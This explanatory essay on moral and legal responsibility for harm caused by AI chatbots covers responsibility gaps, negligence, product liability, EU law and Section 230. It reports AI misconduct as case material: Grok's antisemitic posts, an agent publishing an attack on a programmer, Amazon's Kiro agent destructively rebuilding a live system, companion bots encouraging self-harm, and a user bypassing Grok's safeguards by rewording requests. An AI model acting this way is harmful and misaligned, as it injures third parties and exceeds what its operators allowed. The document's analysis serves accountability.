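Even complete records would not settle how much to blame each person. Thompson points out that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults, even when every fault has been found. Leaving old instructions in a codebase is ordinary carelessness, yet in this case it contributed to 16 hours of antisemitic posts on a worldwide network. Blaming an engineer in proportion to that harm would be unfair, but the victims may find it trivial if the blame matches only the carelessness.

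Thompson's remedy is to appoint people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and change it where necessary. If it fails again, everyone knows whose job it was to prevent that. These overseers must be independent yet know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside it. At a chatbot company, an overseer could be answerable for how the prompt, the filter and the public threads work together, which is not the job of anyone who looks after only one of them.

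### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016) discusses harm caused by acts that are morally neutral in themselves in *Faultless responsibility*. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together injure somebody, neither of them necessarily meant the injury. Moral theories that focus on intentions tend to overlook such harm. Floridi starts with whether the people affected are worse off.

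He proposes a procedure named after back-propagation, the method that adjusts a neural network's connections by sending its error back through them. Investigators identify the harm and the network of people and systems that caused it. They treat every member of that network as fully responsible by default, whatever each one intended. Anyone who can show they played no part is released from responsibility. The members change what they do, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable.

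Two Dutch Supreme Court cases illustrate the idea. In a 1948 case, three cyclists rode side by side, where Dutch law allows only two. The court held all three fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat was moored beside three others, where the law allowed only three. The court held only the fourth boat responsible, because correcting the situation would have been much harder for the others.

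Floridi's procedure is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish anyone, but it is open to the objection that it makes innocent people responsible. He accepts that the objection is reasonable. He replies that some cases are simply tragic, and people find themselves responsible for things they could not have prevented. In other cases, he says, everyone knows the rule beforehand, as Dutch cyclists do, and can act on it.

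Advance notice is a good answer for a chatbot company's managers, who can learn the rule and change the product. It is weaker for a junior employee who might lose their job by objecting, and Floridi concedes that a successful executive can protest more easily. It is no answer for people whose forum posts entered the training data years earlier, because they could not have known that a chatbot would learn from their posts, and most cannot withdraw them now.

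The Dutch cases suggest a better limit on responsibility than causal involvement. The court distinguished the cyclists from the boats by who could readily correct the situation, which is a form of control. If responsibility depends on the ability to correct, the forum members are not responsible, while the developer and deployer still are. Floridi allows for this when he suggests assigning responsibility in proportion to each party's ability to avoid the harm. This would also reduce a problem he acknowledges, that cautious people may abandon useful work if they are fully responsible for whatever their colleagues do.

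Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, proposes a narrower kind of responsibility without fault. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything right. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but the parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he would wrong them if he dismissed it as nothing to do with him.

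Kiener concludes that harm from AI leaves many people responsible, rather than a responsibility gap. Engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers may all have to answer for the same accident. Forum members do not have to, because they had no duty to guard against the replies of a future chatbot. This supports the view that someone abused by a chatbot is owed an explanation, and perhaps an apology, before anyone has proved carelessness. But it does not refute Matthias, because a person can owe an answer without deserving blame.

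### Release, monitoring and what remains

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues against both the pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it, since both assume that technology has created one.

The simplest argument against a responsibility gap is that the people who release an unpredictable system control that decision and know that they cannot foresee everything the system will do. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that what looks like a machine's decision always results from objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose.

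Matthias partly concedes the point, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. But he treats this as a separate matter and says there may have been no safe alternative. He argues that society cannot do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as medical diagnosis. Neither a warning nor an appeal to necessity does much to excuse a company whose chatbot posts hate speech. A warning reaches the chatbot's users, but the people the chatbot attacks may never have used it. Society also needs a bot that joins strangers' arguments less than it needs a cancer test in a region with no pathologist.

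Control and foresight also increase after release. Once a company learns that its chatbot has posted a hateful reply, it can foresee more of them, even if it could not have foreseen the first. Matthias notes that agents act out of their creators' sight, so a creator may discover a fault very late. Late discovery is a weak excuse when the replies are public and the company could be reading them. The operator of the AI agent that published a post attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh may not have ordered or expected the post, but chose to leave the agent running for six days afterwards.

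Some harm is still nobody's fault. Before researchers described emergent misalignment in 2025, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on flawed code had little reason to expect it to praise Nazis. If the company had also tested the chatbot sensibly, monitored it and acted quickly, it would not deserve blame for the first such reply. Matthias is right about a case like this, but accidents without fault are familiar. In his own example, a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Once a surprising behaviour is published, other companies ought to know about it, although new models will behave in new and surprising ways.

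Harm can also occur without blame when a company has both control and foresight. Any setting of a hate-speech filter lets some abuse through or blocks some legitimate discussion. A company that chooses the setting well knows that some hateful replies will get through, and it could prevent them by closing the service. If it is not to blame for them, that is because the risk was justified, so the gap argument does not explain this case.

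Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because autonomous machines could relieve people of certain painful choices. Setting a filter is a minor example of such a choice, since someone loses whatever the company decides. But a company has an interest in describing its choices as tragic, and failing to prevent hate speech is not a tragic choice when the company could easily have prevented it.

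### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is obviously to blame for a failure, people may blame whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

Her evidence comes from well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room did not directly display the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a wrong reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

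In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The aircraft's warnings made the error harder to recognise. At the most extreme angles, the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back when a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but news reports focused on the pilots.

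Elish found the same pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

These operators may have been partly at fault. The pilots made a fatal mistake, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television programme. Elish argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified. She chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common such misplaced blame is, and she includes an exception. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six known massive overdoses, and the manufacturer did receive blame. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and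 inquiries had already identified the fault by the time the press reported it. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident.

The user is often the person most directly involved in a chatbot scandal. Microsoft blamed users for Tay's behaviour, and Musk blamed them for Grok's. Some users did provoke the bots, but they did not design the bots, which were easy to provoke.

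An employee who reviews flagged replies is in a similar position. Most of the replies are harmless, so some hateful ones will get through, and the company can then blame the person who approved them. Medsker and Virmani warn that human review often works as a liability shield. They argue that it is a safeguard only if reviewers know why the system proposes an action, have time to consider it, and have the power to stop it.

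Medsker and Virmani's main example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, responded to a defect by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which took down a service in mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure, which is too strong a claim. Nobody could have stepped in once the deletion began, but someone could have given the agent narrower permissions or applied Amazon's two-person approval rule to it. The people who designed the safeguards are therefore mainly responsible.

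### Blaming the system

Most philosophers think that current AI systems cannot deserve blame. If they could, there might be no responsibility gap. According to Porter and colleagues, the usual reasons are that AI lacks consciousness, understanding or the ability to act for reasons of its own. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target. Grok resumed attacking "Steinberg" after admitting its mistake. In a person, that would suggest an insincere apology, but a language model's apology is no evidence that blame has affected it.

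This could change, since a machine that feels is at least conceivable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces the neurons of a person in pain, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. It is hard to say at what point the pain would have to stop. But the ability to feel would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

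Even if a machine deserved blame, the people behind it would not necessarily be cleared, because blaming one wrongdoer does not always reduce the blame another deserves. If a manager puts an employee known for racist rants in charge of answering customers, both are to blame for any racist replies. Mukherjee and Chang describe a legal parallel in Roman law. Enslaved people could do wrong but had no legal personality, and their masters were liable for their business dealings to the extent that the masters had authorised them. A developer might be less to blame for the conduct of a machine that could itself be blamed if the developer had good reason to trust it, just as an employer who hires carefully is less to blame for an employee's misconduct.

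Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring moral responsibility to current AI systems could help people and companies avoid their own. Medsker and Virmani attribute the temptation to hold AI responsible partly to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without instructions at each step, while philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral laws. A chatbot can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being something we can morally blame. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which the airline was not responsible.

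## Negligence and defective products

Nobody can sue a chatbot, so a person harmed by one needs a claim against the people or companies behind it. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* describes one such claim, for negligent misrepresentation, against Air Canada. A customer lost money by relying on information about a discount from the chatbot on the airline's website, and a tribunal awarded him $812.02.

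Emergent hate speech is a harder case. Suppose a chatbot on a social network answers a hostile thread with an antisemitic accusation against a local teacher. A reader believes the accusation, attacks her and breaks her arm. Thousands of Jewish users also read the post and feel insulted or afraid. The teacher could sue for negligence, which requires careless conduct, or under product-liability law, which requires a defective product. Claims by the users who were insulted or afraid would probably fail under both.

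### The elements of negligence

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of negligence in American law: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury.

A judge decides whether the company owed the teacher a duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage and leave it to the jury. Most state courts still ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and most of them look at the particular plaintiff's injury rather than the general kind of risk. Abungu thinks this stage most needs reform, because a judge who describes the risk narrowly can end the case before a jury hears it.

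If there was a duty, the jury asks whether the company took reasonable care. It considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company expects its chatbot to provoke four attacks a year, each causing a loss of $500,000. A filter costing $1 million a year would prevent three of them, or $1.5 million in losses, so leaving it out is negligent. But the formula counts only losses that the law recognises. If insults to other users don't count, a company's chatbot could abuse thousands of people without the company being negligent under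 the formula.

Breach depends on the risk a company took, whatever the result. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent. By the same reasoning, a company that connects an unfiltered chatbot to hostile threads is careless even while the chatbot posts nothing hateful, although nobody can sue until it harms someone.

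To prove factual causation, the teacher has to show that her injury would probably not have happened without the company's carelessness, and ablation tests can help her do this. In the earlier three-factor example, the chatbot gave hateful replies in 30 of every 100 runs with the instruction to mirror the thread's tone, and in 6 without it. At least 24 of every 30 hateful replies, or 80 per cent, therefore depended on the instruction. The usual civil standard is more than 50 per cent, so the instruction probably caused any given hateful reply. The missing filter also meets this standard, at 60 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one reply can have several necessary causes. Some courts have reasoned similarly about drugs and chemicals, accepting that a substance that more than doubles the risk of a disease probably caused a given patient's case.

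The company has the logs, which is a practical problem for the teacher. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that injured people and courts are at a disadvantage compared with the experts who built the system, and that causation is hard to prove whether a claim rests on fault or a defect.

Proximate causation limits how far liability extends along a chain of events. Courts generally ask whether the injury was the kind of harm that the conduct was careless for risking. The company would argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain. A court would reject that argument if the company should have expected some readers to act on such accusations.

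An insult, unlike a broken arm, usually doesn't count as an injury in negligence law. American courts allow negligence claims for purely emotional distress only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant also put the claimant in physical danger. English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness. Most people who read the post would therefore have no negligence claim, however careless the company was.

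### How generally to describe the harm

Whether an emergent output was foreseeable depends largely on how someone describes it:

| Description of the harm | Could a company have foreseen it by 2026? |
|---|---|
| The exact words about this teacher | No |
| A hateful accusation against a named person | Yes, at the latest since Grok's posts about "Steinberg" in July 2025 |
| Hate speech from a public chatbot | Yes, since Tay in 2016 |
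| Some kind of harm from software | Yes, but this would cover almost anything |

Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. Courts have no fixed rule for choosing between these approaches, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same post.

The best description of the harm is arguably the one a company could have acted on. An output filter can block a hateful accusation however it is worded, but an engineer who knows only that software sometimes causes harm would not know what to change.

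The comparison with Tay still leaves the teacher with a difficulty. Her injury is a broken arm, and Tay's tweets are evidence that chatbots abuse people, not that readers then attack those people. Better evidence would be that similar accusations online have led to violence, or that the company had received threats against people its chatbot had named.

A company may also claim that nobody can foresee what a neural network will do, because its workings are a black box. Abungu replies that developers chose the black box when they trained a large network for accuracy without requiring that anyone be able to explain its output. Simpler models such as decision trees are easier to explain, but developers usually reject them as less accurate. Abungu argues that a company should not escape liability because of unpredictability it accepted for the sake of performance. Pointing to competitors who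 made the same choice doesn't help the company, since courts have held that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

This argument is weaker for chatbots than Abungu suggests. A decision tree can't hold an open-ended conversation, so the alternative to an unpredictable chatbot is often no chatbot, and few courts would call it careless merely to release one. But a company that cannot predict its chatbot's replies can still decide where to publish them and what to check first. Abungu proposes only that judges accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the facts when they decide breach and proximate causation.

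### When no component could make the error alone

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, argued that courts could not apply these rules to networks of interacting programs. He imagined an air-traffic system called Alef, made of programs written by radar manufacturers, pilots, controllers and other programs. These programs constantly join and leave the system, and some rewrite others. Alef might mistake a pilot's sudden descent to avoid a collision for a fuel problem. No single program could have made that error, and the combination that made it may have disappeared by the time anyone investigates. Karnow called such an error emergent, "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements".

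Karnow accepted that many programs and people would be causes in fact, but thought a court would have difficulty selecting the proximate cause from among them. If someone lights a match and an ordinary factory burns down, the match is the obvious cause, but if the factory tests matches in a room filled with inert gas and oxygen leaks in, people blame the leak. Courts choose by asking who should have foreseen the harm and could have prevented it. Karnow argued that nobody fits that description in Alef's case, and that the programs do not persist long enough for a court to single one out. He concluded that courts should treat Alef's misjudgements like an unexpected storm, for which no human is liable.

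Karnow proposed a Turing Registry to pay the victims instead. A developer would submit an agent for testing and pay a premium based on its risk, which would be higher for an agent that could make more decisions by itself. The registry would attach an encrypted certificate, and airlines, hotels and other businesses would admit only certified agents to their systems. If a certified agent contributed to a disaster, the registry would pay without determining fault or proximate cause, though it would still have to establish that the agent was a cause in fact.

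Karnow saw several weaknesses in his scheme. People would sue over what the registry covered, and testers might be unable to estimate an agent's risk. Since agents can change or copy parts of themselves, he suggested certifying the messages they send rather than the programs. He admitted that the registry might not cover harm outside the network, such as a power cut in the area around an airport. The teacher is in the same position as the people living there, because she runs no system that could have refused an uncertified chatbot, so a registry for hate speech would have to pay members of the public directly. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) also proposes a fund, on the grounds that some AI systems fail the law's foreseeability test.

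Karnow's argument fits Alef better than it fits most chatbots. He wrote that it makes sense to hold people liable if they can avoid the injury in future, but that nobody can do this with Alef short of banning intelligent agents. The operator of a public chatbot usually can, and can also save the whole context and run it again. The argument is stronger for open networks of agents that belong to different owners, where nobody has the complete record. Karnow was still doubtful in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), which suggested that companies that sell or use autonomous robots were unlikely to be held liable under either negligence or strict liability.

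Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, avoid much of Karnow's problem by changing what a court looks for. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents as failures of a whole system of machines, people and organisations. On this view, an AI hazard is a set of conditions, including what the AI system lets people do, where they use it and how the organisations behind it are run. A court therefore need not find the technical cause of one bad output.

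Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* illustrates the approach with companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Companies marketed some of these products to people with poor mental health, let children use them and offered personas such as "possessive girlfriend". Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple conversational programs. Nobody could have predicted the exact messages, but anyone who considered these facts together could have foreseen dependency and emotional abuse.

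In the teacher's case, the hazard is a chatbot that mirrors the tone of hostile public threads and publishes its replies unchecked. Describing the hazard this way also makes it easier to say what care each party owed. The developer could test how the model responds to hostile text and warn its customers, while the deployer could install a filter and make someone responsible for how the parts work together.

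Fraser and Suzor's approach helps more in proving foreseeability and breach than causation. Even if the whole arrangement was dangerous, the teacher has to show that better care would probably have prevented this post. The approach also risks hindsight bias, since almost any arrangement looks dangerous after an accident. Courts try to avoid this by considering only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

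### California's ban on blaming the machine

California Civil Code section 1714.46 (enacted by AB 316), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it covers a chatbot.

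The statute still allows a defendant to raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. Opponents of the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that such evidence remains available for other purposes.

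A company therefore cannot argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected such a post. AB 316 leaves unforeseeability intact as one of the two defences that Monash Lens warned about. It probably bars the other, a broken chain of causation, if the AI's autonomy is the only reason given for the break, but courts will have to decide how to distinguish that argument from permitted evidence about causation.

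The ban may have little practical effect. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The statute also creates no new claim, so the teacher would still have to prove all five elements. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its main value is probably to prevent a court from accepting the defence in a future case where the machine is more capable and the defence more persuasive.

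### Later repairs as evidence

When a company repairs its chatbot after a scandal, a claimant in an American federal court generally can't use the repair as evidence that the company was careless with the old version. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a later measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely is not admissible to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products unrepaired until a lawsuit ended. A repair is also weak evidence of carelessness, because careful companies make repairs after accidents too.

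The rule does not stop a claimant from using the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. If a deployer denied that it could have filtered its chatbot's replies, the teacher could point to the filter it installed the following week. Many courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. Deleting three lines from a prompt is a repair, but the ablation results that identified those lines may be admissible, as may a public statement about what went wrong.

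Rule 407 protects a company only against claims for injuries that happened before the repair. Someone harmed by a second outbreak could use the company's response to the first as evidence that it knew of the danger. State rules can differ. For example, California courts exclude evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence but have allowed it in strict product-liability cases.

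### Defective products in the United States

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. Its supporters argue that it guarantees compensation and places the cost of injuries on those who profit from the activity. In most American states, someone who keeps an animal known to be dangerous is strictly liable if it injures a person, even if the keeper fenced it in carefully. Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they are unlikely to extend this to ordinary chatbots because these are in common use and rarely cause physical injury. Someone harmed by a chatbot therefore has a better chance of winning compensation under strict liability for defective products.

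Under American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. xAI's account of Grok's July 2025 posts could support such a claim, because the company said old instructions had returned by mistake. The argument is untested, and a court might answer that manufacturing defects concern a faulty item in a sound product line, whereas every user of Grok received the same system.

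A design defect affects the whole product line. States use two main tests for it, sometimes in combination:

| Test | Question | The teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Was the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect? | Would an ordinary person expect a chatbot to incite hatred of a named stranger? |
| Risk and utility | Did the design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually compared with a reasonable alternative? | Would a filter have prevented enough harm to justify its cost and the harmless replies it blocked? |

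The risk-utility test resembles Hand's formula, so a claimant in a state that uses the test may have to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case. California makes this easier, because once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A replay with and without a filter would be useful evidence under the risk-utility test, because it compares the actual design with a specific alternative.

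Companies usually respond that a chatbot is a service, or that its output consists of ideas, and that neither is a product. A federal court in Florida considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked extensively with characters on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025, the court allowed most of her claims to continue. It held that the app was a product so far as her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the conversations, even if they did the harm, were possible only because of the alleged defects.

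The court also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, this duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general and foreseeable risk to others, which favours claimants because they can describe the harm in general terms. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the app's risks before releasing it. She didn't have to show that they foresaw any particular conversation with her son.

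The ruling on the claim against Google is especially relevant to emergent harm. Garcia alleged that Google supplied the underlying model and computing infrastructure. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in integrating it into the product, and the integration made the product defective. A model developer could therefore be liable for helping to build a combination that turned out to be dangerous, even if its model was safe alone. Merely publishing similar technology would not make it liable.

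Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending to chatbots the reasoning courts had developed in lawsuits over addictive social media. But the ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and at that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early victories may offer false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the reasoning.

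Another Florida case concerns violence against third parties. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of learning the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone. This argument describes the risk narrowly, in terms of one shooter's plans, but it could be described more broadly as the risk that some users plan violence and a chatbot may encourage them.

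Earlier rulings on liability for crimes by third parties differ. Karnow cites a California ruling that McDonald's was not liable for a mass murder it could not have foreseen at one of its restaurants, and another that a landlord was liable for a rape in a poorly secured garage. OpenAI's position differs from both if, as the claimant alleges, its product took part in the conversation before the crime. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other claimants to use that suit as a model, whether or not it succeeds.

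*Garcia* is a useful but imperfect precedent for the teacher. She never used the chatbot, but Florida allows foreseeable bystanders to bring strict product-liability claims. She would have to base her case on the missing filter and the decision to connect the chatbot to hostile threads, because a complaint about the antisemitic accusation would concern the ideas it expressed. The company would reply that a complaint about the design can't be separated from one about the content, since the only harm a filter prevents is the publication of certain words.

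### The European Union's new directive

European Union legislation has settled part of this argument. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product-liability directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Grok's posts of July 2025 came too early for the directive to apply. A chatbot released before that date in 2026 can still be covered if its maker later modifies it substantially, because the modified version counts as newly placed on the market.

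A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. These factors suit emergent harm well, since a claimant can argue that a chatbot was unsafe in combination with the search engine or social network it was built to work with.

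The claimant does have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove for someone without access to the company's records. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
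|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

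The last presumption comes closest to answering Karnow. A claimant who cannot separate the causes inside a complex system may need to show only that a defect probably caused the harm, and the company then has to prove otherwise.

A maker can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It might have protected a company whose fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment before researchers described the effect, but it would be hard to use for hate speech in general. A company that controls its software's updates cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came in an update after release, as xAI's restored instructions did.

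It is uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's words. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude information such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare its chatbot's replies to the newspaper column. A claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply, much as Garcia argued in Florida.

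A claimant who wins that argument must also have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Under the recitals, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not create liability by itself. The teacher could claim for the injury to her arm and for a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The other users who felt insulted or afraid could claim nothing under the directive, even if thousands of them combined their complaints. A company can therefore publish widely read hate speech and owe no compensation under these rules if nobody suffers one of the listed kinds of damage.

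The directive binds governments rather than companies, so victims also depend on each member state to write it into national law, which it must do by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. The victim may instead have a claim against the state for failing to act.

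In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion measure for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. It was not limited to the same list of damage, so it could have helped with discrimination claims where national law already allowed them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Two months later, Mozilla (2025) proposed a similar approach, in which companies along the supply chain would share liability for proven fault and courts would ease the burden of proof. For now, anyone in the EU who wants compensation for an insult alone has to rely on national law, including the rules on defamation and hate speech.

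## Liability for what a chatbot says

The teacher could also sue for defamation over the accusation itself, whether or not anyone attacked her. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and courts can usually tell who made it. It is harder to tell who made a statement in a chatbot's reply, because a company runs the system, a user prompts it, and other people wrote the posts and web pages in its context. In the United States, the result of a lawsuit depends heavily on whose speech the reply is.

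### Company, user, third party or nobody

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for other people's content. A court cannot treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Reason gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the poster is responsible and Meta is not. The First Amendment limits what speech the government can punish and when a court can award damages for it.

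| Whose speech is the reply? | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | No immunity | Protects the company, with exceptions such as defamation |
| The user's | Immunity for the company | Protects the user, with the same exceptions |
| A third party's, such as a quoted website | Immunity for the company | Protects the website's author, with the same exceptions |
| Nobody's | Probably no immunity, because there is no other content provider | Protects no speaker, but may protect people's right to read the reply |

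xAI has argued that the user is responsible. It sued a man whom it accuses of using Grok to make sexual abuse images of children. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the company says that Grok refused his requests and that he kept altering them to get round its safeguards. Claimants in London and Baltimore argue the opposite, that xAI must answer for what Grok generates. Blaming the user makes most sense when the user was trying to get the harmful output. It does not explain Grok's remark about the surname Steinberg, because that user had only asked who a woman was.

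In the United States, Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose its immunity even if it is only one of several authors. Courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Its contribution is slight if a user pastes in a libel and asks the chatbot to repeat it, but hard to deny if the chatbot adds an accusation that nobody supplied.

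Two rulings by a federal judge in California on 24 March 2026 suggest how courts may apply Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes them. Both cases concerned Facebook advertisements that scammers used to promote Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The tool needed the scammers' "inspiration", he wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 barred the claim.

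In a hostile thread on X, this reasoning would protect the platform from liability for a user's antisemitic post and for showing it to more people, but not for a new accusation in Grok's reply. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge ruled that a federal securities statute barred their claims because they had argued that Meta helped write the false statements.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a company's defence that its language model only rearranges what other people have written should fail if the chatbot was the first to make the false claim. It also cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange words they have encountered and are still liable for libel.

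Volokh has since discussed, in a recording for the Hoover Institution (2026), why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though his remark was not binding. A bill to make this exclusion explicit failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that its sponsor, Josh Hawley, had expected courts to extend the immunity as far as they could. Courts now seem more reluctant to apply it when a company asks for early dismissal, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

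A company without Section 230 immunity may still be protected by the First Amendment. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes an expected trade-off in which a company gets less immunity but more constitutional protection the more the content is its own. A ruling in August 2026 made this less certain. Meta, TikTok and Google had challenged a California law on addictive feeds for children, and a federal judge held that their recommendation algorithms promote users' speech rather than the platforms' own. The case is on appeal. Crowell & Moring warn that a feature that generates new text could lose both protections. For that to happen, a court would have to find that the company created the text but that the text was not the company's expression.

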